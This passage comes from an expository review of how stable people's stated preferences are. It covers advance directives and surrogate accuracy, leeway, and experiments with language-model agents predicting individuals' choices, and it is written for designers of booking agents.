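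Forgetfulness or a passing mood could explain that result, but neither easily explains what Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found when they asked the same question three times in a row and told people beforehand. Even then, 71% chose differently at least once, mostly on questions where neither option was clearly better. Some people may want to mix their choices, as an investor who can't decide between two stocks might buy some of each. A traveler who switches between window and aisle seats might also prefer a mix, which they would lose if an agent always booked the seat they chose more often.

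Over longer periods, the stability of answers depends on the kind of question. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults a battery of 39 measures of risk taking and tested 109 of them again after six months. People's descriptions of their own risk taking were much more stable than their choices between gambles. That favors asking "How do you feel about tight connections?" over drawing conclusions from two or three choices. But descriptions can also stay the same because people remember how they like to describe themselves, and a stable description may still predict bookings badly.

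Researchers hope to train kidney allocation systems on public opinion, so studies have tested whether people make the same moral choices about who should get a kidney when asked again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between the same pairs of patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, though the samples were small.

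Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. Participants compared patients on eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. They made 60 comparisons per session, and six of these came back twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes swapped so that people wouldn't recognize them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient and less so when the features conflicted.

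This puts a ceiling on the match rate. If a user gives their usual answer 80% of the time, no agent that lacks some clue about today's mood can match more than 80% of their choices. An agent that copies a single earlier answer will do worse, because that answer may itself have been one of the exceptions. If each answer is independent of the others, the expected match rates are:

| How often the user gives their usual answer | Agent copies one earlier answer | Agent follows the majority of three | Agent knows the usual answer |
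|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |

Asking three times improves results by four to six percentage points but triples the number of questions. That improvement doesn't justify the extra questions for a $30 seat fee, but it might for a decision the agent will repeat every week.

Most of the mismatched answers also matter less than they seem to. If a user wavers between flights A and B because $220 seems about the right price for seven hours, either flight will do. But users can also waver when the stakes are high. Making flight B $10 cheaper would settle the choice for an indifferent user, but not for someone torn between a work commitment and a sister's graduation, who could deeply regret the wrong booking. An agent that only sees the answers change can't tell these two users apart.

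### Noise, construction or no preference

Researchers disagree about why answers change, and an agent should respond differently depending on who is right.

People may have a settled preference but express it with errors, in which case the agent should ask more often and average the answers. Noise can even produce patterns that look like a systematic bias. Loomes and Pogrebna work through a case of 100 identical people who value two bets equally but are less sure about the riskier one. By chance alone, a simple test on these people would find about 12 apparent reversals in the usual direction and 3 in the other. But this kind of noise doesn't produce 117 reversals in one direction and 1 in the other, or people who price a bet above £12 and then reject it eight times out of eight for one that pays at most £12.

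Slovic's explanation, in his 1995 article "The Construction of Preference", is that people often work out what they want while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Asking for a sum of money draws attention to the £50, while offering a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. This fits Loomes and Pogrebna's slider data, in which each format gave orderly answers that had little to do with the other format's. Averaging more slider answers would only estimate the slider's effect more precisely. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) concluded that interviewers need something like a building code. If the interview helps form the preference, the interviewer is responsible for forming it well, for example by having people consider all their objectives and the range of each before asking for numbers.

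Some people may have no preference. Political scientists have worried about this since 1964, when Converse found that answers to some policy questions barely correlated when the same people answered them again. He called these responses non-attitudes. People give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences to the ratings that companies use to train language models. In one widely used dataset, they found people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person saw a model answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting and an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, and there is little in such an exchange to have a view about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a model's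 neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. This rater could have had a reason each time, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the paper calls this case a constructed preference.

They sorted 44 such inconsistencies and classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as failures of the rating task and 2% (one case) as a real but unsettled view. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in all 44 cases, so these figures don't mean that most ratings reflect no real view. The sorting also required judging whether the content gave people anything to care about, and someone else might judge that differently.

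In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests are, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two requests in each pair equivalent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The difference may reflect a constructed preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, or the person may not have understood the second request, which sounds more like routine engineering.

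In this dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding such raters would produce a better model.

When a user has no real preference (a "non-attitude"), an AI travel agent may still act on whatever answer they give. A user asked to choose between row 14 and row 16 will probably name one to be polite. If the agent then pays a $30 seat fee to get row 14 on 20 trips, it has spent $600 on a preference the user doesn't have. Survey researchers have found that answers change dramatically when people can say "don't know". A preference form should therefore offer "I don't mind" for every attribute, and the agent should choose the cheapest option when the user gives that answer.

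Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may also really change their minds. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models. In one group of 147 people, whose answers and models both stayed fairly stable, the models gradually came to rely on fewer features. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. For another 153 people, both the answers and the models' weights changed. Models of individuals in this group had error rates 16 percentage points higher than those for the stable group, and in three of four tests the errors increased as the training data got older.

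Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to ask for reasons. They also tried a model trained on everybody's answers together, which predicted individuals less well in every group. The model was a version of GPT-2, from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same data. All the sessions took place within about two weeks, whereas people may have to live with their end-of-life wishes for years, which makes those wishes a harder test.

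An agent can sometimes tell these cases apart. Suppose it repeats both questions a week later to the traveler who valued an hour at $62.50 with swing weights and $25 with matching. If the new answers are $60 and $27, they are stable but depend on the format, so more repetition won't help and the agent should ask the traveler to resolve the conflict. If they are $35 and $80, the traveler may be guessing, and the agent should fall back on actual choices or on "I don't mind". Neither repeating the questions nor changing their format would reveal a misunderstood word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people can be perfectly consistent about a word that means something else to the interviewer. A user who always asks for a "comfortable" flight may mean legroom, while the agent keeps booking short layovers.

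### Getting people to reconcile their answers

If a user gives conflicting answers to two questions, the obvious remedy is to show them the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested something close to this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked people which consistency rules they wanted their decisions to follow. One rule was that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you should prefer X to Z. People then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both.

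Most people wanted to follow the rules, and when they revised something, they changed their choices more often than they gave up the rule. Few people accepted reversed versions of the rules, which suggests that they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered. So at least some inconsistencies are mistakes by people's own standards, and an agent that points them out helps the user.

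But some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left the conflict unresolved. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, students read arguments for and against a basic rule of expected utility theory, and as a group they hardly moved toward the rule. The rules in these experiments are also easier to agree with than a price. Someone can see that preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X makes no sense, but logic doesn't tell a traveler whether an hour is worth $25 or $62.50. Nielsen and Rehbeck also didn't track people's later decisions, so revised answers may be more consistent without being better guides.

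The way the agent presents the conflict also matters. "You said $25 an hour, but your weights imply $62.50" pressures the user to defend a number. Describing the booking each answer would lead to gives them more to think about: "Going by one of your answers, I'd book the 17-hour flight for $420. Going by another, I'd book the 10-hour flight for $640. Which would you want, and why?" This is still a choice, so the response will tilt toward whichever attribute the user finds easier to defend. Asking for the reason helps with that. The agent can use a reason such as "I need to be awake the next morning" on other trips, and it may turn one doubtful number into a conditional preference.

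The agent can also record a range instead of a single figure. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, a person always prefers one bet to £7 and always prefers £8 to that bet, but wavers over a second bet at every sum from £6 to £10. Both bets are valued at £7.50, but an agent could rely on that figure only for the first.

A range that comes from repeating one question in the same format will usually be too narrow. A typical person's four slider values for the long shot had a standard deviation of about £3 to £4, but the average gap between slider and choices was nearly £12. A useful range has to cover answers from different formats.

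For our traveler, that means storing a range of $25 to $62.50 an hour. For a flight that saves seven hours, only extra fares between $175 and $437.50 are then in doubt, and for those the agent can ask the traveler or choose the flight with the smaller possible regret. If the traveler later narrows the range to $33 to $40 an hour, only extra fares between about $230 and $280 remain in doubt, and the agent can buy flight B without asking.

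A wide range of answers needs a note explaining the variation. A user may answer differently each time because they don't mind where they sit, or because they can't decide whether to miss a graduation. The agent can take the cheapest seat in the first case, but in the second it should stop and ask, however many times the user has answered before.

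## Medical advance directives as a record of standing preferences

An advance directive records a person's instructions for medical decisions they may become unable to make. One kind, the living will, lists the treatments they would accept or refuse. The lawyer Luis Kutner proposed the living will in 1969, and California passed the first law recognizing such documents in 1976. Another kind appoints a health care proxy, a person who makes the decisions on the patient's behalf. Many people use both.

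A 1990 US law requires health care institutions with Medicare or Medicaid funding to tell patients about both options (Burkle, Mueller and colleagues, 2012, *Physician perspectives and compliance with patient advance directives*). Many patients use neither. For them, most states rank the relatives who may decide (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Researchers call anyone who decides for a patient a surrogate, whether the patient or the law chose them. Surrogates should use "substituted judgment", which means making the choice the patient would have made. An AI agent has nearly the same job when it acts on standing preferences and can't reach its user.

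Living wills mostly contain conditional preferences, such as "no ventilator if I am permanently unconscious", which are hard to write well. *Beyond Advance Directives* (Tulsky, 2005) describes Mr. N, a 55-year-old whose scans suggested pancreatic cancer. He valued physical functioning above a longer life and didn't want to spend a long time "hooked up to machines", but he wouldn't agree to forgo resuscitation until his doctors had confirmed the cancer. A form with only a question about resuscitation would not have recorded this condition, and a doctor reading it after the diagnosis could have wrongly concluded that he still wanted to be resuscitated.

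### How well surrogates predict

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose correctly, so they use hypothetical cases. In one, patients imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months their doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. They say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predict their answers.

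*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, physicians were less accurate than the surrogates.

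A match rate like this means little without a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that surrogates' predictions matched patients' choices 76.5% of the time across four scenarios. The match rate was highest, at 96%, when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who predicted the drug for every patient would have been right more often than the surrogates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.18 for that scenario. An agent could get a high match rate the same way, by always predicting that a thrifty user will take the cheaper flight, but it would be wrong on every trip for which the user would have paid more.

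In some cases, the surrogates may also appear wrong because the patient would have answered differently on another day, as many people did in the experiments that repeated a question.

### Directives and discussions

In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether written instructions help surrogates predict a patient's wishes. They studied 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates these patients had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group had no directive to consult. The other four groups read a directive the patient had filled in, which covered either specific scenarios or general values, and two of these groups also discussed it with the patient.

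Neither kind of directive significantly improved surrogates' accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment, with or without the discussion. But among pairs in which the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion made surrogates feel they understood the patient better and made the pairs more comfortable. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where discussions seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. An AI agent that responded the same way would ask fewer questions and make just as many mistakes.

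Some studies are more encouraging. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) includes a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted patients' preferences better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022), a palliative care doctor went through the directive with patients and caregivers in Portugal. A month later, agreement had risen on 8 of 12 questions, compared with 3 of 12 in the control group. The number of pairs who agreed on resuscitation rose from 21 of the 29 to 24. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily have missed a useful improvement.

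Family members may gain little from a directive because they already have firm beliefs about what the patient wants, or because they choose what they would want for themselves. An agent meeting a new user is more like the hospital doctors in a related experiment by Coppola and colleagues (2001), who didn't know the patients. These doctors predicted some of the patients' choices better after reading a directive with specific scenarios, while the patients' regular doctors didn't benefit from directives.

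### Whether wishes last

Years may pass between writing a directive and using it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) found 24 studies with enough data to calculate how often wishes stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Seriously ill patients were more consistent than older adults without a serious illness, which is a problem for living wills because people are supposed to write them while still healthy.

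A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less encouraging. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable after a single change at any point. Suppose no patient changes their mind, but each gives their usual answer only 90% of the time. After two interviews, 18% will appear to have changed, and after seven, the largest number in the review, 52% will. Murali and colleagues found more instability in studies with more interviews and take this as a sign of how quickly wishes shift, but some of it could be noise that repeated interviews make easier to see.

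The count also includes people who changed their minds and later changed back, so their original directive would be correct again. A surrogate or an agent needs to know whether the directive matches the person's preferences on the day of the decision, and neither review can show that.

Still, noise can't explain all the changes in patients' wishes, because some followed events in their lives. Cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In one heart failure study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive treatment. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in wishes, though only nine of their studies examined it. Getting sicker may matter less than how patients understand and feel about their illness, which medical records don't show very well.

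### The case against the living will

In *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004), Fagerlin and Schneider argued that living wills fail because they depend on a long series of steps. People have to write one, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document then has to reach the people treating them, who have to follow it. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 33% of the time.

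Fagerlin and Schneider thought the second step was the worst problem, because people struggle to predict what they will want in an illness they have never had. They recommended that governments stop promoting living wills and encourage people to name a proxy, which is a much simpler choice. They made an exception for patients who face a specific decision soon and have strong views about it.

Software could prevent some of the failures of advance directives, because an agent can store a preference and retrieve it every time, whereas hospitals often lose track of what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Storing a preference reliably doesn't help, though, if the person didn't know what they would want when they stated it.

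Defenders of living wills can cite evidence that they are usually followed. Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) studied older Americans who had died after losing the ability to decide. Of those whose living wills asked for limited care, 83% received it, and of those who asked for comfort care, 97% received it. These figures come from relatives' accounts, and many of the patients might have received the same care without a living will. Requests for treatment that others would be inclined to withhold are a harder test, but only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them received it.

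### Preparing the proxy instead

Sudore and Fried (2010) argued that traditional advance planning has patients make premature decisions based on incomplete information. They proposed that planning should instead prepare patients and surrogates to make good decisions with doctors when the time comes. Under this approach, a patient might tell a daughter, "Being able to talk with my family matters more to me than living longer", and leave her to apply that to decisions about a ventilator or a feeding tube.

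People seem to find broad preferences easier to state than specific ones. In *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease* (2020), patients could say in general terms whether they wanted to continue dialysis or would refuse life in a vegetative state, but many couldn't say what they would want in specific hypothetical situations.

It is less clear that broad statements lead to better decisions. In Ditto and colleagues' trial, surrogates who read about the patient's values predicted the patient's wishes no better than those who read nothing. Goals also don't seem to last longer than specific treatment preferences, since Murali and colleagues found that both changed at similar rates. In the kidney trial, only ten surrogates took full part in the planning, and just three came to understand the patient's views better.

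Planning does have other benefits. In *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital* (2019), 92% of patients in the planning group had a directive when they left, compared with 33% in the control group. Their average score for conflict about their decisions was 13, compared with 36. However, only 37 patients in the planning group gave answers at discharge, while 20 did not. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019) reports that earlier conversations should make deciding easier and give surrogates more confidence, but don't make them more likely to decide by imagining what their partner would choose.

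The strongest result in favor of planning comes from an Australian trial by Detering and colleagues (2010), in which trained staff helped older hospital patients discuss their goals, name a surrogate and record their wishes. Among the 56 patients who died within six months, doctors and family knew and followed the patient's wishes in 86% of cases with planning and 30% without. This measure counts a case as a failure if nobody knew the wishes, so the program could score well just by getting them written down. The program also combined goals, a named surrogate and specific wishes, so the trial can't show that goals work better than treatment choices.

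Sudore and Fried could fairly reply that matching a hypothetical answer is the wrong test, because their method aims at good decisions in circumstances the patient never imagined. But the quality of those decisions is much harder to measure, and existing trials mostly show that planning produces more documents and makes families more comfortable. A developer has reason to collect users' goals as well as their rules, but not to assume that goals will make an agent's predictions more accurate.

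### How strictly to follow the instructions

Matching a patient's stated wishes matters less if the patient wanted others to be free to override them, a freedom researchers call leeway. In 1992, Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be best for the patient. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway. Two patients with identical directives could therefore differ widely in how strictly they want them followed.

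Later studies found even less demand for strict adherence to patients' stated preferences. *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) drew on interviews with two groups of hospital patients who were older or seriously ill. In one group 71%, and in the other 78%, said that if they lost the ability to decide, they would prefer their family and physician to make the resuscitation decision rather than follow the patient's own stated preference.

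Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, interviewed 337 older outpatients and their surrogates. Very few wanted to record specific treatment choices and have others follow them without exception. Of the patients who wanted a directive, half preferred one with only general values or goals. Just 9% thought the surrogate should have no leeway. Surrogates often misjudged how much leeway patients wanted to give them, and on average thought they should have less.

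People may grant leeway because they haven't thought much about it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, tested this with 503 people aged 50 or older. Participants imagined being unable to decide for themselves and said whether they would want to take part in four studies of Alzheimer's disease, and whether a close relative could go against that answer.

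| Imagined study | Would take part | Would give some or complete leeway | Would give complete leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 92% | 71% | 15.5% |
| Spinal fluid test | 84% | 69% | 14.5% |
| Vaccine | 55% | 61% | 9.1% |
| Gene transfer by brain surgery | 48% | 57% | 9.7% |

Kim and colleagues then invited some participants to spend a day hearing from experts and discussing the ethics in small groups. Afterwards, support for leeway stayed the same or grew slightly. A month later, 71% of the discussion group would give leeway for gene transfer, the riskiest study. So the answers don't seem to come from ignorance. However, most people chose "some" leeway, and the survey never defined "some".

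The participants' reasons are useful to agent designers. Those who gave leeway mostly said that their relative might have information nobody had when they gave the instruction, such as evidence that a vaccine had become safer. Those who refused tended to see any departure from the instruction, even one based on better information, as a violation of their right to decide.

People were also more willing to let a relative overrule their wish to join a study than their wish to stay out of one. Of those who wanted to take part, 74% to 81% would let a relative keep them out, while only 36% to 43% of those who didn't want to take part would let a relative enroll them. Many people would apparently let someone cancel a risk they had agreed to, but not impose one they had refused. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since Puchalski and colleagues found that patients who didn't want resuscitation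 were more likely to leave the decision to family and physicians.

An agent should ask about leeway separately. According to *A review of paper-based advance care planning aids* (2018), six of the ten forms that help people choose a surrogate already ask about it. One option on such forms is "I want my loved ones to do exactly what I've said", and another lets the family do whatever brings them peace. An agent could ask its user the same kind of question about each important rule. A user who says "Never over $600" might let the agent break that rule in an emergency, or might allow no exceptions.

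### Predicting patients from other patients

If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, a statistical prediction might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this in 2007 with a very simple patient preference predictor, a program or rule that uses what other people say they want to estimate what a patient would choose. Their rule predicted that a patient would want lifesaving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise.

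The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the surrogates' usual 68%, probably because the scenarios suitable for the test were easier. So a rule that used no information about the individual patient was about as accurate as people who had often known the patient for decades. Shalowitz and colleagues expected a version that used patients' age, religion and other characteristics to be more accurate.

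But methods that are equally accurate on average can make very different mistakes. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority is always wrong about everyone else in that situation. A son who knows his father would want every possible treatment could make the right choice for him. Similarly, an agent that relies on the average traveler's tradeoffs will keep booking the wrong flights for a user with unusual tastes, even if its overall match rate is high.

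Surrogates have other objections. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests, not the patient's likely choice. Participants wanted surrogates to keep control over how decisions are made, and they worried about bias against minority groups and about hospitals using predictions to deny expensive care. Users have a similar reason to distrust a company's prediction of their wishes if the company profits from what the agent books.

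A deeper objection is that acting on a correct prediction may still fail to respect the patient. If people of a patient's age and religion usually refuse a treatment, that is evidence that the patient would too, but it isn't the patient's reason for refusing. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether patients care more about which decision is made or about who makes it.

Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized predictor that partly answers this objection. It would adapt a large language model to a patient's own writing, medical records and earlier choices, so its predictions would rest on evidence about that person. They described and defended the design but didn't test it on patients. Outside medicine, researchers have tried a similar idea by building AI agents from long interviews. A medical version would have an added problem, because years of a healthy person's emails may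 contain nothing about ventilators, and a language model can still produce a convincing answer.

### What carries over to software agents

The biggest difference from medicine is that most users can still answer questions when a decision comes up. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare people for decisions in the moment, which in medicine usually means preparing someone else to decide for the patient. An agent can often message its user, so standing preferences would mainly cover decisions too small to justify a message or too urgent to wait for a reply.

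Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. Suppose an agent wrongly predicts its user's choices 32% of the time, the same rate as surrogates. If the user can cancel a bad booking with $5 worth of effort, mistakes cost an average of $1.60 per booking. If each mistake costs $217.50 and can't be undone, the average is about $70. The $1.60 figure assumes that the user notices each mistake in time to cancel.

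An AI agent that books travel also has a chance to learn from its mistakes on every trip, whereas a surrogate may make one decision about a ventilator and never find out whether it was right. A developer can test how often the agent's predictions match the user's choices before letting it buy anything. Ditto and colleagues' trial of surrogates shows why this is worth doing, since a good conversation during setup could leave both sides feeling well understood without improving the agent's predictions.

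The medical evidence applies most directly when an agent can't reach the user and can't undo the action, such as buying nonrefundable tickets or deleting files. Even then, users might give a company's software much less leeway than the patients in these studies gave a spouse, a child or a doctor.

They might still let an agent hold back. In the earlier example, a user tells an agent to buy a flight when the fare falls below €300, then decides not to go. If the user had given the agent leeway only to delay or skip purchases, it could see that the user had canceled the hotel and not buy the unwanted ticket, but it still couldn't spend more than the user had approved.

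## Experiments with AI agents built from people's own answers

Researchers can rerun the surrogate experiment with a language model in place of the spouse or child. They give the model some of a person's answers and measure how often it matches the person's other decisions. Some of these agents have done clearly better than a guess based on what most people choose, and others have done no better. How well an agent does depends a lot on what the person supplied and what kind of decision it had to predict.

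### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared two ways of telling an agent about someone's attitude to risk. Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still visible, they spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices. One saw the subject's earlier choices, and the other saw only the instructions.

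To set each subject's bonus, a computer picked one of four sets of decisions about the new lotteries: the subject's own, those of the agent with the choices, those of the agent with the instructions, or those of whichever agent the subject had chosen to rely on. It then played one lottery from that set for real, so vague instructions could cost the subject money. Subjects didn't know that their own new choices would be used to score the agents, so they had no reason to choose whatever would make their instructions look good.

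| What the agent had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, at about four-tenths of a choice over 13 lotteries. Most of the 74% doesn't depend on knowing the person, since an agent with no information got 65%. The figure for instructions is also slightly inflated, because Ellis and Huang left out six people whose instructions gave the agent no information, such as one who wrote only "select A", and real users will write instructions like that too.

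The agent did as well with two of a person's choices as with a whole set of written instructions, but only when those choices came from questions that divided people, either the harder ones or those designed to reveal departures from standard theory. In the easy questions, one lottery was better in every respect or had a much higher average payout. Nearly everyone picks that lottery, so the choice reveals little about the person. Similarly, preferring a 10-hour flight for $420 to a 17-hour flight for $640 reveals nothing about what an hour is worth to someone, whereas a choice between flights A and B separates people who value their time differently.

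The problem with the instructions was how people wrote them, not that they used words. When Claude wrote a description of each subject from the 13 choices, following the same directions the subjects had received, an agent using that description did about as well as one that saw the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects'. They also used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often, while the subjects favored "highest" and "chance". Which model writes the description also matters, since GPT-5.4 matched 71% of choices using its own descriptions and 74% using Claude's.

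The people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory were the hardest to predict, particularly from their own instructions. The best-known violations go back to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people who prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40 switch when both chances are cut to a quarter, choosing a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. Under the theory, their preference should stay the same because both chances shrank in proportion. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general type per person. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each extra reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent that had the instructions and 2.6 points for the one that had the choices.

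Their explanation is that these people have more to describe. "I like a sure thing" is a fair description of the first choice, but an agent that takes it as a general preference for safety will get the second one wrong. The person's choices show the switch even if no one notices it or puts it into words.

Subjects weren't good at telling which agent would serve them better. When one agent did outperform the other, 56% of subjects had chosen it, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Their choices mostly matched their beliefs about the agents, but they greatly overestimated the difference between them. With only 13 lotteries and such a small average gap, luck must often have decided which agent did better, so even subjects with good judgment could often have chosen the wrong one. Still, a user's confidence in a method is a poor reason for a developer to adopt it.

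An agent could use both a subject's choices and their instructions, but someone then has to decide which it should follow when they conflict. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A user who switched models could therefore get different purchases from the same information.

The test was also fairly easy, because the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic formula for risk to each person's 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of the later choices, so the language model had no advantage over simple statistics. This is unsurprising, since every new option again combined only money and probability. The formula would be useless for deciding whether to keep forgiving an unreliable friend, however, and a model trained on a great deal of writing about people might do better there.

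### What a one-hour interview leaves out

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested how well GPT-5 could predict people's answers to dilemmas after reading an interview with them. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions on topics such as their priorities, fears, relationships and compromises, then three to five follow-up questions based on what they had said. The participants spent about an hour typing their answers. They then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as what to do about a friend who repeatedly cancels. Most of the dilemmas offered three or four courses of action.

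The model scored 0.400 with the whole interview and 0.392 with no information about the person, where 1 would mean predicting everything correctly. Giving each participant the most common answer among the others scored 0.407. Leaving out the follow-up questions, or replacing the transcript with a summary, hardly changed the result. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored follow-ups and four fixed ones, using the fixed ones instead also made little difference. With 46 participants, the study could have missed an improvement of three or four percentage points, but not a large one.

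Su and colleagues then investigated whether the wrong predictions arose because participants had not given useful information or because the model had failed to use it. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed all 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions, with access to each person's real answer. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The predicting model had missed a relevant passage in 4%, failed to combine separate passages in another 4%, and drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage in 7%.

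In three-fifths of the 85%, the participant had said something related but too general to settle the question. For example, someone might say that loyalty matters to them without saying how many canceled dinners they would put up with.

Claude found relevant evidence in the interviews for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and 15% of the wrong ones, but it knew the answers and may have seen evidence because it expected to. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which Claude saw only the interviews and the questions. It found something relevant in 52% of the 782 combinations of person and question, but the person had made an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. Where Claude found evidence, choosing the option it favored would have matched the person's actual answer in 35% of cases, compared with 48% for choosing the majority's answer.

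A second model, from OpenAI, repeated both audits with much the same results. No human checked either model's labels, which is a weakness because deciding what counts as "evidence that sets one option apart" requires judgment.

The interviews contained information about participants, but not the kind that settled the dilemmas. With the follow-up questions included, GPT-5 could name a participant's Myers-Briggs personality type within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33% without them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews draw out traits but not the policies people use to decide. When the model had a suitable passage and still went wrong, it tended to follow rules, keep the peace and honor every obligation. For example, it chose to talk things over with the friend who kept canceling, while participants chose to pull back. An agent with this tendency might keep patiently emailing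 a supplier its user had already decided to drop.

Participants may also have had few consistent policies to find. Five pairs of questions posed the same tradeoff in different forms. In one pair, participants chose between a local and a global cause for a donation, and elsewhere rated a statement on the same issue. They took the same position both times in only 33% of pairs, about what random picks among three positions would produce. Some of the inconsistency comes from the scoring, because choosing an option with no counterpart in the other question, such as donating nothing, automatically counted as inconsistent. Participants may also have seen a real difference between situations that the researchers considered equivalent. But the agent's predictions were consistent in 48% of pairs, so they implied steadier principles than participants' own answers did.

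### Why two-hour interviews seemed to work

The best-known experiment of this type had a much more encouraging result. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories, families, work and views on society. Participants then completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behavior, agents given the interviews predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. A November 2026 revision using Claude Opus 5.5 gives similar figures, which can be compared with those for the dilemmas.

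| | Survey questions (Park and colleagues) | Dilemmas (Su and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
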